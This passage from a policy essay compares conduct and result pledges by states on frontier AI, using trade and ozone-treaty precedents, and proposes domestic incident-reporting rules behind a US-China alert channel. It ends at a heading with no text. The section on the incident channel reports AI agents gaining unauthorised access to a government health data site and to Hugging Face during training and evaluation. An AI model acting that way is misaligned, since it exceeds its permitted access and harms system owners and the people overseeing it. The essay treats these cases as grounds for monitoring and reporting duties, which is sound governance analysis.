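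A narrower argument would start from the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, which arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships. The International Court of Justice held that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. That rule would cover a government that knew a developer's system was attacking foreign networks and did nothing, so the argument would not need the precautionary principle.

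Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, the duty they propose would not replace a pledge. It leaves states wide discretion over the means, so two governments could agree that it exists and still disagree about licensing or a limit on training compute. It is also hard to enforce in the states where it matters most. Druzin and colleagues count on human rights bodies that can hear complaints, but the United States has not accepted the procedure for individual complaints to the Human Rights Committee, and China has never ratified the covenant the committee monitors.

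### The case for each kind of pledge

Conduct pledges suit governments that do not control the companies. A government can pass a law, carry out inspections or set a budget even if a developer behaves badly, and it rightly takes the credit or blame because it performs the promised act itself. Other governments can easily check compliance by reading the statute, counting inspectors and asking for the record of fines, without seeing inside a laboratory. Only pledges that name the steps have these advantages. If a state promises only its best efforts, reviewers have to imagine everything it might have done and decide what was reasonable, which the International Court of Justice concedes "may be a complex operation".

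The objection to promising conduct is that a state can keep its word by passing a law that changes nothing. Suppose a government promises to require safety plans from frontier developers. If its law accepts any document labelled a safety plan, developers can submit what they have already published, and the government can report success. A state that chooses its own steps will also be tempted to choose the easiest. Even steps chosen in good faith can become outdated, since a test that challenges this year's models may be trivial for models in three years.

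The Court has said that a state does not comply by adopting a policy as a "mere formality". The policy must be able to achieve the goal, and officials must enforce it with some vigilance. Applying this standard requires a stated goal to judge the policy against and somebody with the authority to judge it. Climate law has temperature goals, national targets and a court that was willing to interpret them. If an AI pledge promises a law without naming its purpose, reviewers have no goal to judge the law against.

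Result pledges set a goal and let each state choose its means, which is useful when legal systems differ as much as those of China, Britain and the United States. European Union directives work this way. They bind member states to a result but leave the form and method to them. A result pledge also makes it easier to see when a law is useless, because untested models keep appearing despite it. It also survives changes in technology better than a list of steps does.

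Under international law, states can promise results even where private conduct decides the outcome. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, set binding emission limits for 37 developed states and the European Union, and the International Court of Justice has confirmed that missing one may be a wrongful act. But a country's emissions come from millions of sources, so a government can offset one factory's emissions with cuts elsewhere. In frontier AI, perhaps half a dozen companies decide what happens, and good behaviour by five does not cancel a reckless release by the sixth. A prudent government in that position will promise very little, or will promise outcomes that its companies were going to produce anyway and get credit it hasn't earned. States should therefore promise results only when they produce the outcome themselves or can block it, such as what their armies do or what companies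 sell in their markets.

### One pledge written both ways

The Paris declaration on AI safety contains a good candidate for rewriting, the promise to "ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards". The promise names no standard, date or authority, and it is hard to think of an event that would clearly breach it. One of the governments that signed could replace it with a result pledge:

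> From 1 January 2029, no AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations will be offered in our country unless it has passed the tests in Annex A.

Or it could make a conduct pledge with the same purpose:

> By 1 January 2029 we will enact a law that bars any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations from our market until it has passed the tests in Annex A, run by our evaluator. We will give the evaluator at least 50 technical staff. We will order the withdrawal of any untested model within seven days of discovering it, and publish every test, refusal and penalty once a year.

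Both versions cover only the country's own market, because that is what the government controls. The numbers are illustrative. The two pledges come apart once something goes wrong:

| What happens in 2029 | Result pledge | Conduct pledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A developer launches an untested model, and the evaluator has it withdrawn within three days | Broken | Kept |
| Parliament rejects the law, but every developer runs the tests voluntarily and passes | Kept | Broken |
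| The law passes, but the evaluator gets five staff and approves models without running the tests | Broken, though outsiders may never find out | Broken, and the staffing figure gives it away |
| A developer refuses the tests and leaves the country's market | Kept | Kept |
| A model passes every test and then causes a serious accident of a kind that Annex A does not cover | Kept | Kept |

In the first row, the government did what a careful regulator should do but still breached the result pledge. In the second, it did nothing and fully complied. Under the conduct pledge, the first government complies and the second is in breach, but a government that makes this pledge depends on its parliament to keep it. Parliament's failure to act is no excuse under the law of state responsibility, because parliament is an organ of the state. An executive that doubts its majority should promise only to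 introduce the bill, and other governments should treat that as a weaker promise.

Neither version deals with the accident in the last row. A drafter can improve on both by borrowing the structure of Article 4(2), stating the outcome as an aim and promising the steps towards it:

> We aim to ensure that no dangerous model reaches the public untested. If one does, or if a tested model causes serious harm, we will publish an explanation within 90 days and change the tests, the law or its enforcement within a year.

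If a conduct pledge also states a goal, reviewers can use that goal to judge whether a state's law works in practice. A single reckless company does not put the state in breach, as it could under a pledge of results, but the state is in breach if it sees the failure and changes nothing.

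## How earlier pledges of company-controlled results turned out

Long before AI, governments promised results that only companies could deliver. China promised to buy more American goods, and Japan's government accepted a target for sales of foreign chips. The European Union set a goal for research spending and, two decades later, announced huge investments and energy purchases in the United States. Most of the world's governments promised to stop using the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Only the last of these five pledges clearly succeeded. Five cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they differ in features that a drafter can look for in an AI pledge.

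### China's purchases under the Phase One deal

The United States and China signed the Phase One deal on 15 January 2020 to halt a trade war that had begun in 2018. Article 6.2 of the *Phase One Agreement* (2020) required China to "ensure" that its purchases of American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 exceeded the 2017 level by at least $200 billion. Manufactured goods made up $77.7 billion of the increase, energy $52.4 billion, services $37.9 billion and farm products $32 billion. In the same article, the two governments acknowledged that purchases "will be made at market prices based on commercial considerations", so the total China had guaranteed depended on what buyers chose to purchase at those prices.

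Research from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, found that private firms had bought most of the imports covered by the US-China phase one deal, and that tariffs kept those goods expensive in China (cited in Bray and Bermingham, *US-China phase one trade deal likely to give state-owned companies more sway*). Jon Cowley, a trade lawyer in Hong Kong, told Fortune (2020) that Beijing probably could not control what private companies bought, so state-owned enterprises might have to make up the difference.

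Beijing could influence purchases by ordering state-owned firms to buy American goods, waiving its retaliatory tariffs for importers who applied, and putting informal pressure on everyone else. The economist Chang-Tai Hsieh argued that China could have kept its promise only through opaque measures of this kind, such as telling customs inspectors to favour American goods. Hsieh (2022) thought this would have done enormous harm in the long run, because China would have relied even more on methods that the United States wanted it to give up.

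By the best-known tally, kept by Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute, China bought $288.8 billion of the $502.4 billion it had promised, or 57% (The Wire China, 2022). It had promised to match its 2017 purchases for two years and buy an extra $200 billion, so it bought about $14 billion less than if it had bought as much as in 2017 in both years. *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025), from the Office of the United States Trade Representative, puts the commitment at more than $535 billion and the shortfall at more than $217 billion. By that count China bought roughly 59% of what it had promised, and by either count it bought none of the extra $200 billion.

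The Chinese government maintains that it "scrupulously honored" the deal. In *China's Position on Some Issues Concerning China-US Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), a white paper, China's State Council Information Office blames the pandemic and American supply. It says that Boeing built only about 40% as many aircraft in 2020 as in 2019, that much American wheat failed Chinese safety standards, and that American beef cost about 50% more than South American beef. It also says that imports from the United States grew 10.1% in 2020 and 31.9% in 2021. But those rates start from 2019, when the trade war had already depressed trade, while the deal measures purchase increases from 2017.

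The pandemic explains part of the shortfall in 2020, but less of the shortfall in 2021, when China's imports from the whole world grew by 30%. Bown blames the commitments themselves, which he described to Semafor in May 2026 as "completely unrealistic". His institute's report also blames the tariffs that both governments left in place, according to Global Trade Review's *New data reveals failure of US-China phase one trade pact*. China's complaints about the price of beef also suggest that cost was a factor, since private buyers will often buy elsewhere if it is cheaper.

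Neither government used the deal's dispute procedure in 2020 or 2021, and the United States opened a formal investigation only in October 2025, almost four years after the deadline. The two countries have since made another purchase pledge. According to LB.ua's *Китай погодився купити у США по 10 млн тонн вугілля* (2026), the White House announced in September that China will import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of 2027 and 2028. This pledge should be easier to keep because it covers a single commodity that customs officers can weigh, and the Chinese state owns most of the large utilities that burn coal.

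### Foreign chips in Japan

American chip makers held only 8.1% of the Japanese market in the first half of 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact With Japan*, and they accused Japanese electronics companies of refusing to buy foreign chips. The U.S. and Japanese governments reached an arrangement that summer. Its public text named no market share, but negotiators put one in a confidential side letter.

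In the Government of Japan's *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986), Tokyo carefully avoids promising a result. It "recognizes the U.S. semiconductor industry's expectation" that foreign companies' sales will reach slightly more than 20% of the market in five years, considers this possible and "welcomes its realization". It adds that the outcome depends on competition, the sellers, the Japanese buyers and both governments. Tokyo undertakes only to set up an organisation to help foreign firms sell and to "encourage" Japanese companies to buy foreign chips.

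A lawyer would call that a weak conduct pledge, but the American industry treated it as a guarantee. Its trade association titled a 1990 report to the president "A Deal Is a Deal". The Heritage Foundation's *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire* answered that the agreement guaranteed no market share at all, and the wording supports that reading. But in March 1987, six months after the letter, President Reagan had announced penalties over "Japan's inability to enforce" the arrangement, citing access to the Japanese market as well as the sale of chips below cost, according to the text held by The American Presidency Project. So soft wording may not protect a government whose partner can impose tariffs and treats the number as a promise.

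When the arrangement came up for renewal in 1991, the two sides could not agree on how much progress Japan had made. Tech Monitor reported that the Americans put the foreign share at 13% and the Japanese put it at 19%. Japan included the chips that IBM shipped to its Japanese subsidiary, while the Americans left out sales within a company. The letter did not specify a method of counting, so Japan had almost reached the target by its own count but was far short by the American one.

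Japan offered to accept a 20% foreign share as a target if it did not have to guarantee it. According to Bartl's *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, the new agreement, signed in June 1991, dropped most of the earlier concern with low prices and concentrated on market access and "buyer-seller relationships among firms". The foreign share passed 20% in the last quarter of 1992, more than a year after the original deadline.

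It is still unclear how much of that rise the governments caused. According to Tech Monitor, the Japanese side privately admitted that the share would not have reached even 13.1% without the agreement. But Japanese firms were also starting to build more personal computers, which needed American microprocessors, and Korean memory chips also counted as foreign. Government pressure probably mattered, since a fairly small group of electronics companies bought most of the chips and Japan's trade ministry had long experience of pressuring them.

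The arrangement also caused problems. Its rules against cheap exports later proved partly illegal under world trade law. They also raised some chip prices so steeply that American computer makers forced their removal in 1991, as Irwin's *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* recounts.

### Europe's research target

In March 2002 the leaders of the European Union met in Barcelona and agreed to raise spending on research and innovation to nearly 3% of GDP by 2010. They wanted private companies to supply two-thirds of the extra money, according to the European Council's *Research and frontier technologies, education* (2002). Spending stood at 1.9% of GDP in 2000, and business funded 56% of it. In *More Research for Europe*, the European Commission called the goal "ambitious but realistic" and changed it slightly, so that business would fund two-thirds of all research spending rather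 than two-thirds of the increase.

Companies controlled most of the result. Philippe Busquin, the research commissioner, attributed 87% of Europe's gap with the United States and Japan to low private investment, Agence Europe reported. Ministers discussed offering tax breaks, relaxing subsidy rules, increasing public spending and creating a single European patent. Governments could do all of these, but none would oblige companies to hire researchers, and the patent took until 2023.

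EU spending on research and development was still near 2% of GDP in 2010, and Eurostat's figure for 2023 is about 2.2%. Leaders have renewed the 3% goal twice, first for 2020 and then for 2030. Governments also missed the part they controlled. Their third of the goal was about 1% of GDP, but public funding stayed at roughly two-thirds of 1%.

Economists give several reasons why Europe missed its research spending goal. Some point to its mix of industries, because carmakers spend less of their revenue on research than software and chip companies do, and governments cannot quickly change that mix. Others blame fragmented markets or timid public budgets. The ratio of research spending to GDP can also be misleading. It moved closer to the goal in the 2009 recession because GDP fell faster than research spending, even though Europe did no more research. The goal applied to the Union as a whole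 and set no national shares, so no government had to answer for the failure as its own.

### The 2025 trade framework between the EU and the United States

On 27 July 2025 Trump and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, agreed to cap American tariffs on most European goods at 15%. The deal also included $600 billion of European investment in the United States and $750 billion of European purchases of American energy. The two sides described the investment differently from the start. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), "The EU will invest $600 billion" during Trump's term, on top of what its companies already invested each year. According to the European Commission's *EU-US trade deal explained* (2025), companies "have expressed interest in investing" that sum by 2029, and the EU "intends to procure" the energy. In the joint statement in August, companies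 are "expected to invest".

Krugman's *Fossil Fool* quotes two senior European Commission officials who told Politico that the investment was "not something that the EU as a public authority can guarantee". They added that public investment would contribute nothing. Olof Gill, a Commission spokesman, told reporters that the joint statement would be "a series of political commitments" with no legal force (Euronews, 2025).

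According to the law firm Covington (2025), member states choose their own energy mix, so the Commission cannot make governments or companies buy American gas. It also cannot order companies to invest abroad. It can run a platform where buyers pool their demand for gas, but no company has to use it.

Both sums reflected the Commission's assessment of what companies were already planning to spend, according to McNeil, McHugh and Hussein of the Associated Press. If so, the EU was offering as a concession something its companies meant to do anyway. It is plausible that companies had already planned the investment, but hard to believe that they had planned the energy purchases. At the Commission's conversion rate, $750 billion over three years is about €233 billion a year, or roughly two-thirds of the value of all US goods sold to the EU in 2025. The energy figure is also a shaky measure because,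 according to the German Marshall Fund's *Powering Forward*, it refers to the estimated value of long-term supply contracts. These often run for 20 to 30 years and are based on volumes, so the total depends heavily on the assumed price.

The EU has kept the parts of the deal that its institutions control. Member states gave final approval to the tariff cuts on 25 June 2026, just before Trump's deadline, according to The Straits Times' *EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline* (2026), and American industrial goods have entered duty-free since July. In *The EU-US trade deal*, a page updated that month, the European Commission claims to have "fully implemented its main commitments", meaning those on tariffs. The page still mentions buying American energy but no longer gives the $750 billion figure. It mentions neither the $600 billion figure nor the €40 billion of American AI chips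 that the EU had also said it intended to buy.

Schaefer (2025) reported in *Why the EU's $1.35 trillion deal with Trump is an impossible promise* that Commission officials were still insisting in September 2025 that the pledged sums were achievable. Ten months later, Gijs, Munster and colleagues (2026) judged in *All the trade promises the EU and the US never meant to keep* that the energy pledge had never been realistic. The deal runs to 2029, so the investment could still arrive, but it would be hard to distinguish from investment that companies would have made anyway.

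Trade relations between the United States and the EU remain unsettled even though the tariff promises were kept. inSüdthüringen's *Zollkonflikt* reports that the United States proposed a new 15% tariff on EU imports in late November, although the EU considers its side of the deal fulfilled.

### The Montreal Protocol

Two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Under the treaty, "Each Party shall ensure" that its CFC consumption first stays at or below the 1986 level and then falls by half before the end of the 1990s. China's Phase One pledge also used "shall ensure", so the strength of the wording does not explain why the Montreal pledge worked and China's failed.

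Part of the explanation is that the drafters defined a country's consumption as its production plus its imports minus its exports. Governments therefore had to watch only a few factories and the border, and could ignore the millions of people who owned refrigerators. A small number of chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter.

The United States also had the law it needed before it signed the Montreal Protocol, because Congress had amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 to let the Environmental Protection Agency regulate substances that might damage the ozone layer. The agency gave each producer and importer allowances based on how much it had made or imported in 1986, and no company could make or import CFCs without them. The allowances added up to the national limit, so the government kept its pledge by issuing fewer each year.

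Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol's schedule as the science grew clearer. Rich countries ended nearly all production of CFCs by 1996, and developing countries, which had more time and received money from an international fund, did so by 2010. The parties have now phased out about 99% of the substances the treaty originally controlled, and scientists who advise them expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

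Scholars still argue about how much credit the treaty deserves. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the cuts made by 1990 were roughly what each country would have chosen on its own. DuPont's interests give that view some support. CFCs were only a small part of its sales, and a phase-out that applied to every competitor would create a market for the more expensive chemicals it could sell instead. The argument explains the early cuts better than the complete phase-out, which also covered countries and companies with no such interest.

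The treaty has had breaches too. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

### What the ozone pledge had that the others lacked

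The other four pledges asked companies to do more of something, to buy, invest or research. The ozone pledge asked them to stop, which a government can enforce by withholding permission. The cases also differ in four practical ways:

| Pledge | Do a few companies decide? | Is there an agreed measure? | Can the state compel them? | Can companies comply cheaply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese purchases | No, importers are numerous | Mostly, from customs data | Only state-owned firms | No, American goods often cost more |
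| Foreign chips in Japan | Largely | No, 13% or 19% in 1991 | No, only by persuasion | For some kinds of chip |
| European research | No | Yes, though recessions distort it | No | No |
| European investment and energy | No | No | No | Only for what they had already planned |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Yes | Yes, weighted tonnes | Yes, by licence or quota | Yes, for most uses within a decade |

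Japan's chip pledge comes closest to the ozone case, and it was the one that eventually met its target. The small number of buyers and steady pressure seem to have made up for some of the missing legal power. The ozone treaty also required its members to ban imports of CFCs from non-members, and later of products that contained them, so a company could not escape the limits by moving its factory to a non-member country and shipping its output home.

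### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI best meets the condition that few companies be involved, since perhaps half a dozen train the most capable models. But these companies have more at stake than DuPont, which could give up CFCs and remain a large chemical company. OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business to fall back on. The group may also grow, because later developers can often match an earlier model at lower cost. And while every tonne of CFCs has to be made in a factory, anyone who obtains a model's weights can run as many copies as their computers allow, and a licence imposed on the original developer would not bind them.

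The comparison is weakest on measurement. The treaty weights each chemical by the damage it does to ozone and adds up the tonnes. Nobody can measure the danger of AI models this way, and the quantities officials can count, such as compute, track danger only loosely. Scientists could also detect the illegal CFC-11 in the atmosphere without any government's permission. Outsiders can test an AI model once a company releases it, but they have nothing to test if the company keeps the model for its own use.

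The EU and China have suitable legal power over what companies offer in their own markets. The United States, where such power would matter most, is in a weaker position than in 1987, when it signed the ozone treaty with a statute already in place. For frontier models, it has several voluntary arrangements and export controls that are untested for this use.

Whether companies have a substitute depends on what the state pledges. If it pledges that no untested model will reach the public, a developer can sell a tested one instead and lose some time and money, but a developer has nothing comparable to sell if the state pledges a pause in frontier training. The ozone treaty is therefore a fair precedent for the testing pledge but a poor one for the pause. Even good substitutes can cause new problems. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful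 greenhouse gases, and governments amended the treaty in 2016 to limit them too. Testing rules could also create a new problem if developers respond by keeping their most dangerous models in-house.

Trade measures against outsiders would work only if the major producers and users joined. Members of the ozone treaty could threaten outsiders with such measures because the United States and the European Community, which made and used much of the world's CFCs, belonged from the start. If an AI agreement lacked the United States or China, its members would have to ban some of the best models from their own economies, which would probably hurt them more than the developers.

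The treaty's members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. They concluded in 1993 that a ban was not feasible. A customs officer could not tell by looking at a board how the factory had cleaned it. An AI agreement would run into the same problem much sooner, with software that a company abroad wrote using an untested model.

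## Writing a pledge around regulation

The United States used CFC allowances to make its own regulator responsible for getting the behaviour it wanted from chemical companies. A government can do the same with AI by using regulation as its state lever, a power of its own that changes what companies do. It then makes a conduct pledge to pass a rule, pay for its enforcement and enforce it.

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 is a good example, because neither government can make full use of it without such a rule.

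### What the two governments agreed

After Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council confirmed this the next day in almost the same words, with "AI" in place of "SI" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), Bessent had suggested the idea to Chinese officials in Manhattan a few days before and kept chip export controls out of the proposal.

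*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the American text does not define an incident. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Experts who spoke to VOA disagreed about what should trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, suggested an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce many more warnings than Chan's, and earlier.

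### A government can warn only of what it knows

Triolo also said that both governments would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other. Without those rules, the governments could share only the incidents that companies volunteer or victims notice.

A case in Australia shows how long that can take. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government health data site. EconoTimes reports that this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to records tied to individual patients. OpenAI reported the incident to the Australian government on 10 September, more than ten weeks later. If Washington had promised Canberra prompt warnings of such incidents, it could have broken that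 promise all summer without knowing there was anything to report.

A reporting law would not necessarily have helped. California, where OpenAI is based, already had one, but that law counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. The Medicare intrusion probably fell outside it. Part of the gap may also be the time OpenAI took to notice, which a deadline that runs from discovery would not shorten. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage in August.

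The November talks did not visibly close the gap. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Bessent said beforehand he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent's account of the meeting was about military decisions. Neither man announced a definition of an incident or a domestic reporting duty. Officials had scheduled a separate round on AI for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News, and Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

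### Five choices, in order

To deliver on the channel, a government has to write a domestic rule behind it, starting with which developers to cover. California's law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heavier duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. A compute threshold is attractive because officials can check it before a model is finished. But the two countries' thresholds have to cover the relevant companies in both. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of California's threshold. If Beijing copied the California number, it could sign the channel in good faith and still leave out a laboratory that Washington worries about. A low threshold adds little work here, because a company with no incidents files nothing. Testing models before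 release is expensive for every company covered, so a rule requiring it needs a higher threshold.

The next choice is what the rule should require, and the Medicare case is the best guide. The rule should define reportable incidents by what happened rather than by the harm done, so that a company must report an agent that enters a system without the owner's permission even if no one is hurt. It should cover training and testing, since neither the Medicare nor the Hugging Face intrusion involved a customer using a product. It should also require companies to monitor their agents and keep the logs, because otherwise companies that monitor less would have less to report. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that deliberate attacks using AI are a separate category from accidents in research. A company may discover such attacks by monitoring its users, so the rule has to say whether the company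 must report them.

Somebody then has to receive and check the reports. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first AI dialogue, which China's commerce ministry described as part of the trade consultations, Yicai reported. Trade negotiators can pass on a warning, but they cannot read a server log and judge whether a company has left something out. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. In the United States the obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models by agreement with developers and has no inspection powers. A pledge should therefore name an agency and say that the agency can demand records without the company's consent.

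The penalty has to leave a company worse off for hiding an incident than for reporting it. A company that expects a fine for the incident itself has a reason to hide it. Aviation regulators in the United States address this with a confidential reporting system run by NASA. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. An AI rule could similarly save its large fines for companies that conceal an incident or file a false report. Companies will also want assurance that their reports won't reveal their methods to foreign rivals. Triolo expects the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how well the governments protect sensitive information.

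The last choice is the date, and it is worth arguing for a deadline for the law to be "in force" rather than just enacted. In March 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, but the duty could not begin until the responsible agency issued detailed rules. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline and moved the target to May 2026. A pledge to "enact" a reporting law by the end of 2022 would have been kept, even though the law obliged no company to report anything for years afterwards.

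The same five choices would also work for other duties. Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

### What existing laws let a government promise

Several governments have already made some of these choices, and each can build a pledge on its own law today.

| Law | Whom it covers | Reporting deadline | Largest penalty | Main gap for a warning pledge |
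| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties presumed to apply above 10^25 operations | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Models that a company never offers in Europe |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Intrusions that injure nobody |
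| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same developers | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Not yet in force |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules, in force since November 2025 | Operators of networks in China | 4 hours for serious incidents, 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Set by other cybersecurity laws | An agent that breaks into someone else's network |

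The European Union is in the best position to sign a warning pledge because its law already supports most of what the pledge would require. Its duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them, including by demanding documents and issuing fines. A code of practice that most large developers have signed defines "undue delay" by setting reporting deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The remaining gap is models that laboratories in places such as California or Hangzhou use only internally, as in the Medicare intrusion.

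China's position is good for different reasons. Its deadlines are the shortest, and its generative AI rules give regulators a file on every public chatbot. But its incident rules were written for operators whose own networks are under attack. If a Chinese company's agent gained access to a hospital's network in Ohio, the company may not have to tell anyone.

The American laws are harder to write a pledge around. Illinois has followed California and New York with its own measure, SB 315. The United States has the most frontier developers, but their reporting duties are in state law, and only the federal government can conclude an agreement with Beijing.

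### When only the states have the law

A federal government that bases a pledge on state laws is promising the conduct of officials it does not command. The US Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress cannot order state officers to run a federal programme. California's law allows its emergency services office to pass incident reports to the federal government but does not require it to. The federal government could therefore fail to give China a warning it had pledged because the California office had not passed on the report.

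Washington cannot excuse a breach by blaming a U.S. state, because under international law a country is responsible for the conduct of its territorial units. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom American authorities had not told of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the president's directive bound Texas, and that Congress would have to legislate. Congress did not, and Texas executed José Medellín that August. This left the United States in breach of its obligation, although its president had tried to honour it.

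The federal government is also trying to remove the state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge them in court, and the White House has since asked Congress to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Congress had not passed a general pre-emption law by October 2026. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. That makes an override without replacement rules less likely and might make a national reporting law more likely, though Trump could still veto one.

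If an American negotiator cited California's statute as evidence that the United States meets a pledge, other governments could fairly ask why the administration was also trying to overturn it. Until Congress acts, the honest course is to mention state laws in a report as background and to pledge only federal conduct. The president could promise, for instance, that the Justice Department will not sue to block state incident-reporting duties before a federal duty at least as strict takes effect. He can keep that promise without help from Congress or California. A federal law could then set a minimum that states may exceed and require all reports to go to one office.

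### Two proposals that put the duty on the state

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body that would certify jurisdictions. The body would set minimum standards for national regulation and audit whether each state's laws and regulator meet them, but it would not license firms or inspect their models. States would enforce certification by refusing to import goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and by restricting exports of AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to those jurisdictions.

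Aviation already works this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether a foreign airline's home regulator meets international standards, including whether it has enough trained inspectors, rather than inspecting every foreign airline that flies to the United States. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico, and Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023. The airlines had not necessarily done anything wrong, but they had a strong reason to press their government to fix its regulator. The main attraction of the idea for AI is that it gives companies a similar stake in competent regulation at home.

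It also suits a pledge well, since the auditors would look at statutes, budgets and inspection records, which a government controls. It would be hard to enforce at the border, because customs officers could not trace AI-written software, just as they could not trace circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. Members would also need to be willing to decertify the United States or China. The American government is unlikely to accept that at present. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has written that dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance".

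Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals published since 2023 and propose a treaty that combines parts of them. Training above an agreed compute threshold would require rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and internal governance. National AI safety institutes, working as an international network, would supervise the audits and could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable. This treaty is easier to sign than a general moratorium because developers that pass their audits could continue.

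Most of the work would be in giving the institutes the power to pause, which neither Britain's institute nor its American counterpart has today. Each member would have to pass a law granting that power, and it could pledge to do so before the treaty existed. The choice of threshold is the weaker part of the plan. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold would let more dangerous models through each year. The treaty would need a procedure for revising it, and negotiators would probably fight over every revision.

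### Weak enforcement, thin staff and companies that leave

New York City's law on automated hiring tools shows how a requirement can go largely unenforced. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use these tools to publish yearly bias audits. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. Employers have considerable discretion over whether the law covers them, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. But in December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 potential cases.

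Incident reporting is easier to check than bias audits, because an intrusion has a victim who may notice it. A government can publish how many incidents it learned of from companies and how many from victims, journalists or foreign governments. If the second number is large, the reporting law is not working, regardless of the first. Inspectors should also check some companies that have reported nothing, rather than rely heavily on complaints, as the New York agency did.

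Staffing is a harder problem because regulators compete with the developers they regulate for the same engineers. The European Commission's AI Office had about 125 employees in 2025 for the whole Act, and only some of them worked on the most capable models. Fees could fund more staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses, and a handful of frontier developers could easily pay for an office of fifty people. Governments can compete for researchers when they try, as Britain has by recruiting from the leading laboratories into its institute. A good reason to pledge the reporting duty first is that reading incident reports and auditing logs takes far fewer specialists than testing every new model.

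The fear that companies will move abroad is reasonable for some rules and not for others. A rule on sales applies wherever the company is based. When Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT's processing of Italians' data in March 2023, OpenAI blocked the service there, made changes and restored it within a month. Companies do sometimes keep products out of strict markets. In 2024, for example, Meta withheld from the EU a version of its Llama model that could interpret images, and a small country has less influence than the EU. But a developer is unlikely to relocate to avoid filing a report within 72 hours. A strict limit on training could drive companies abroad, because a company could build its next data centre in a country without one and sell the model everywhere else. A government that wants such a limit needs other governments to adopt it too, and it needs some control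 over the chips used for training.

### A specimen clause

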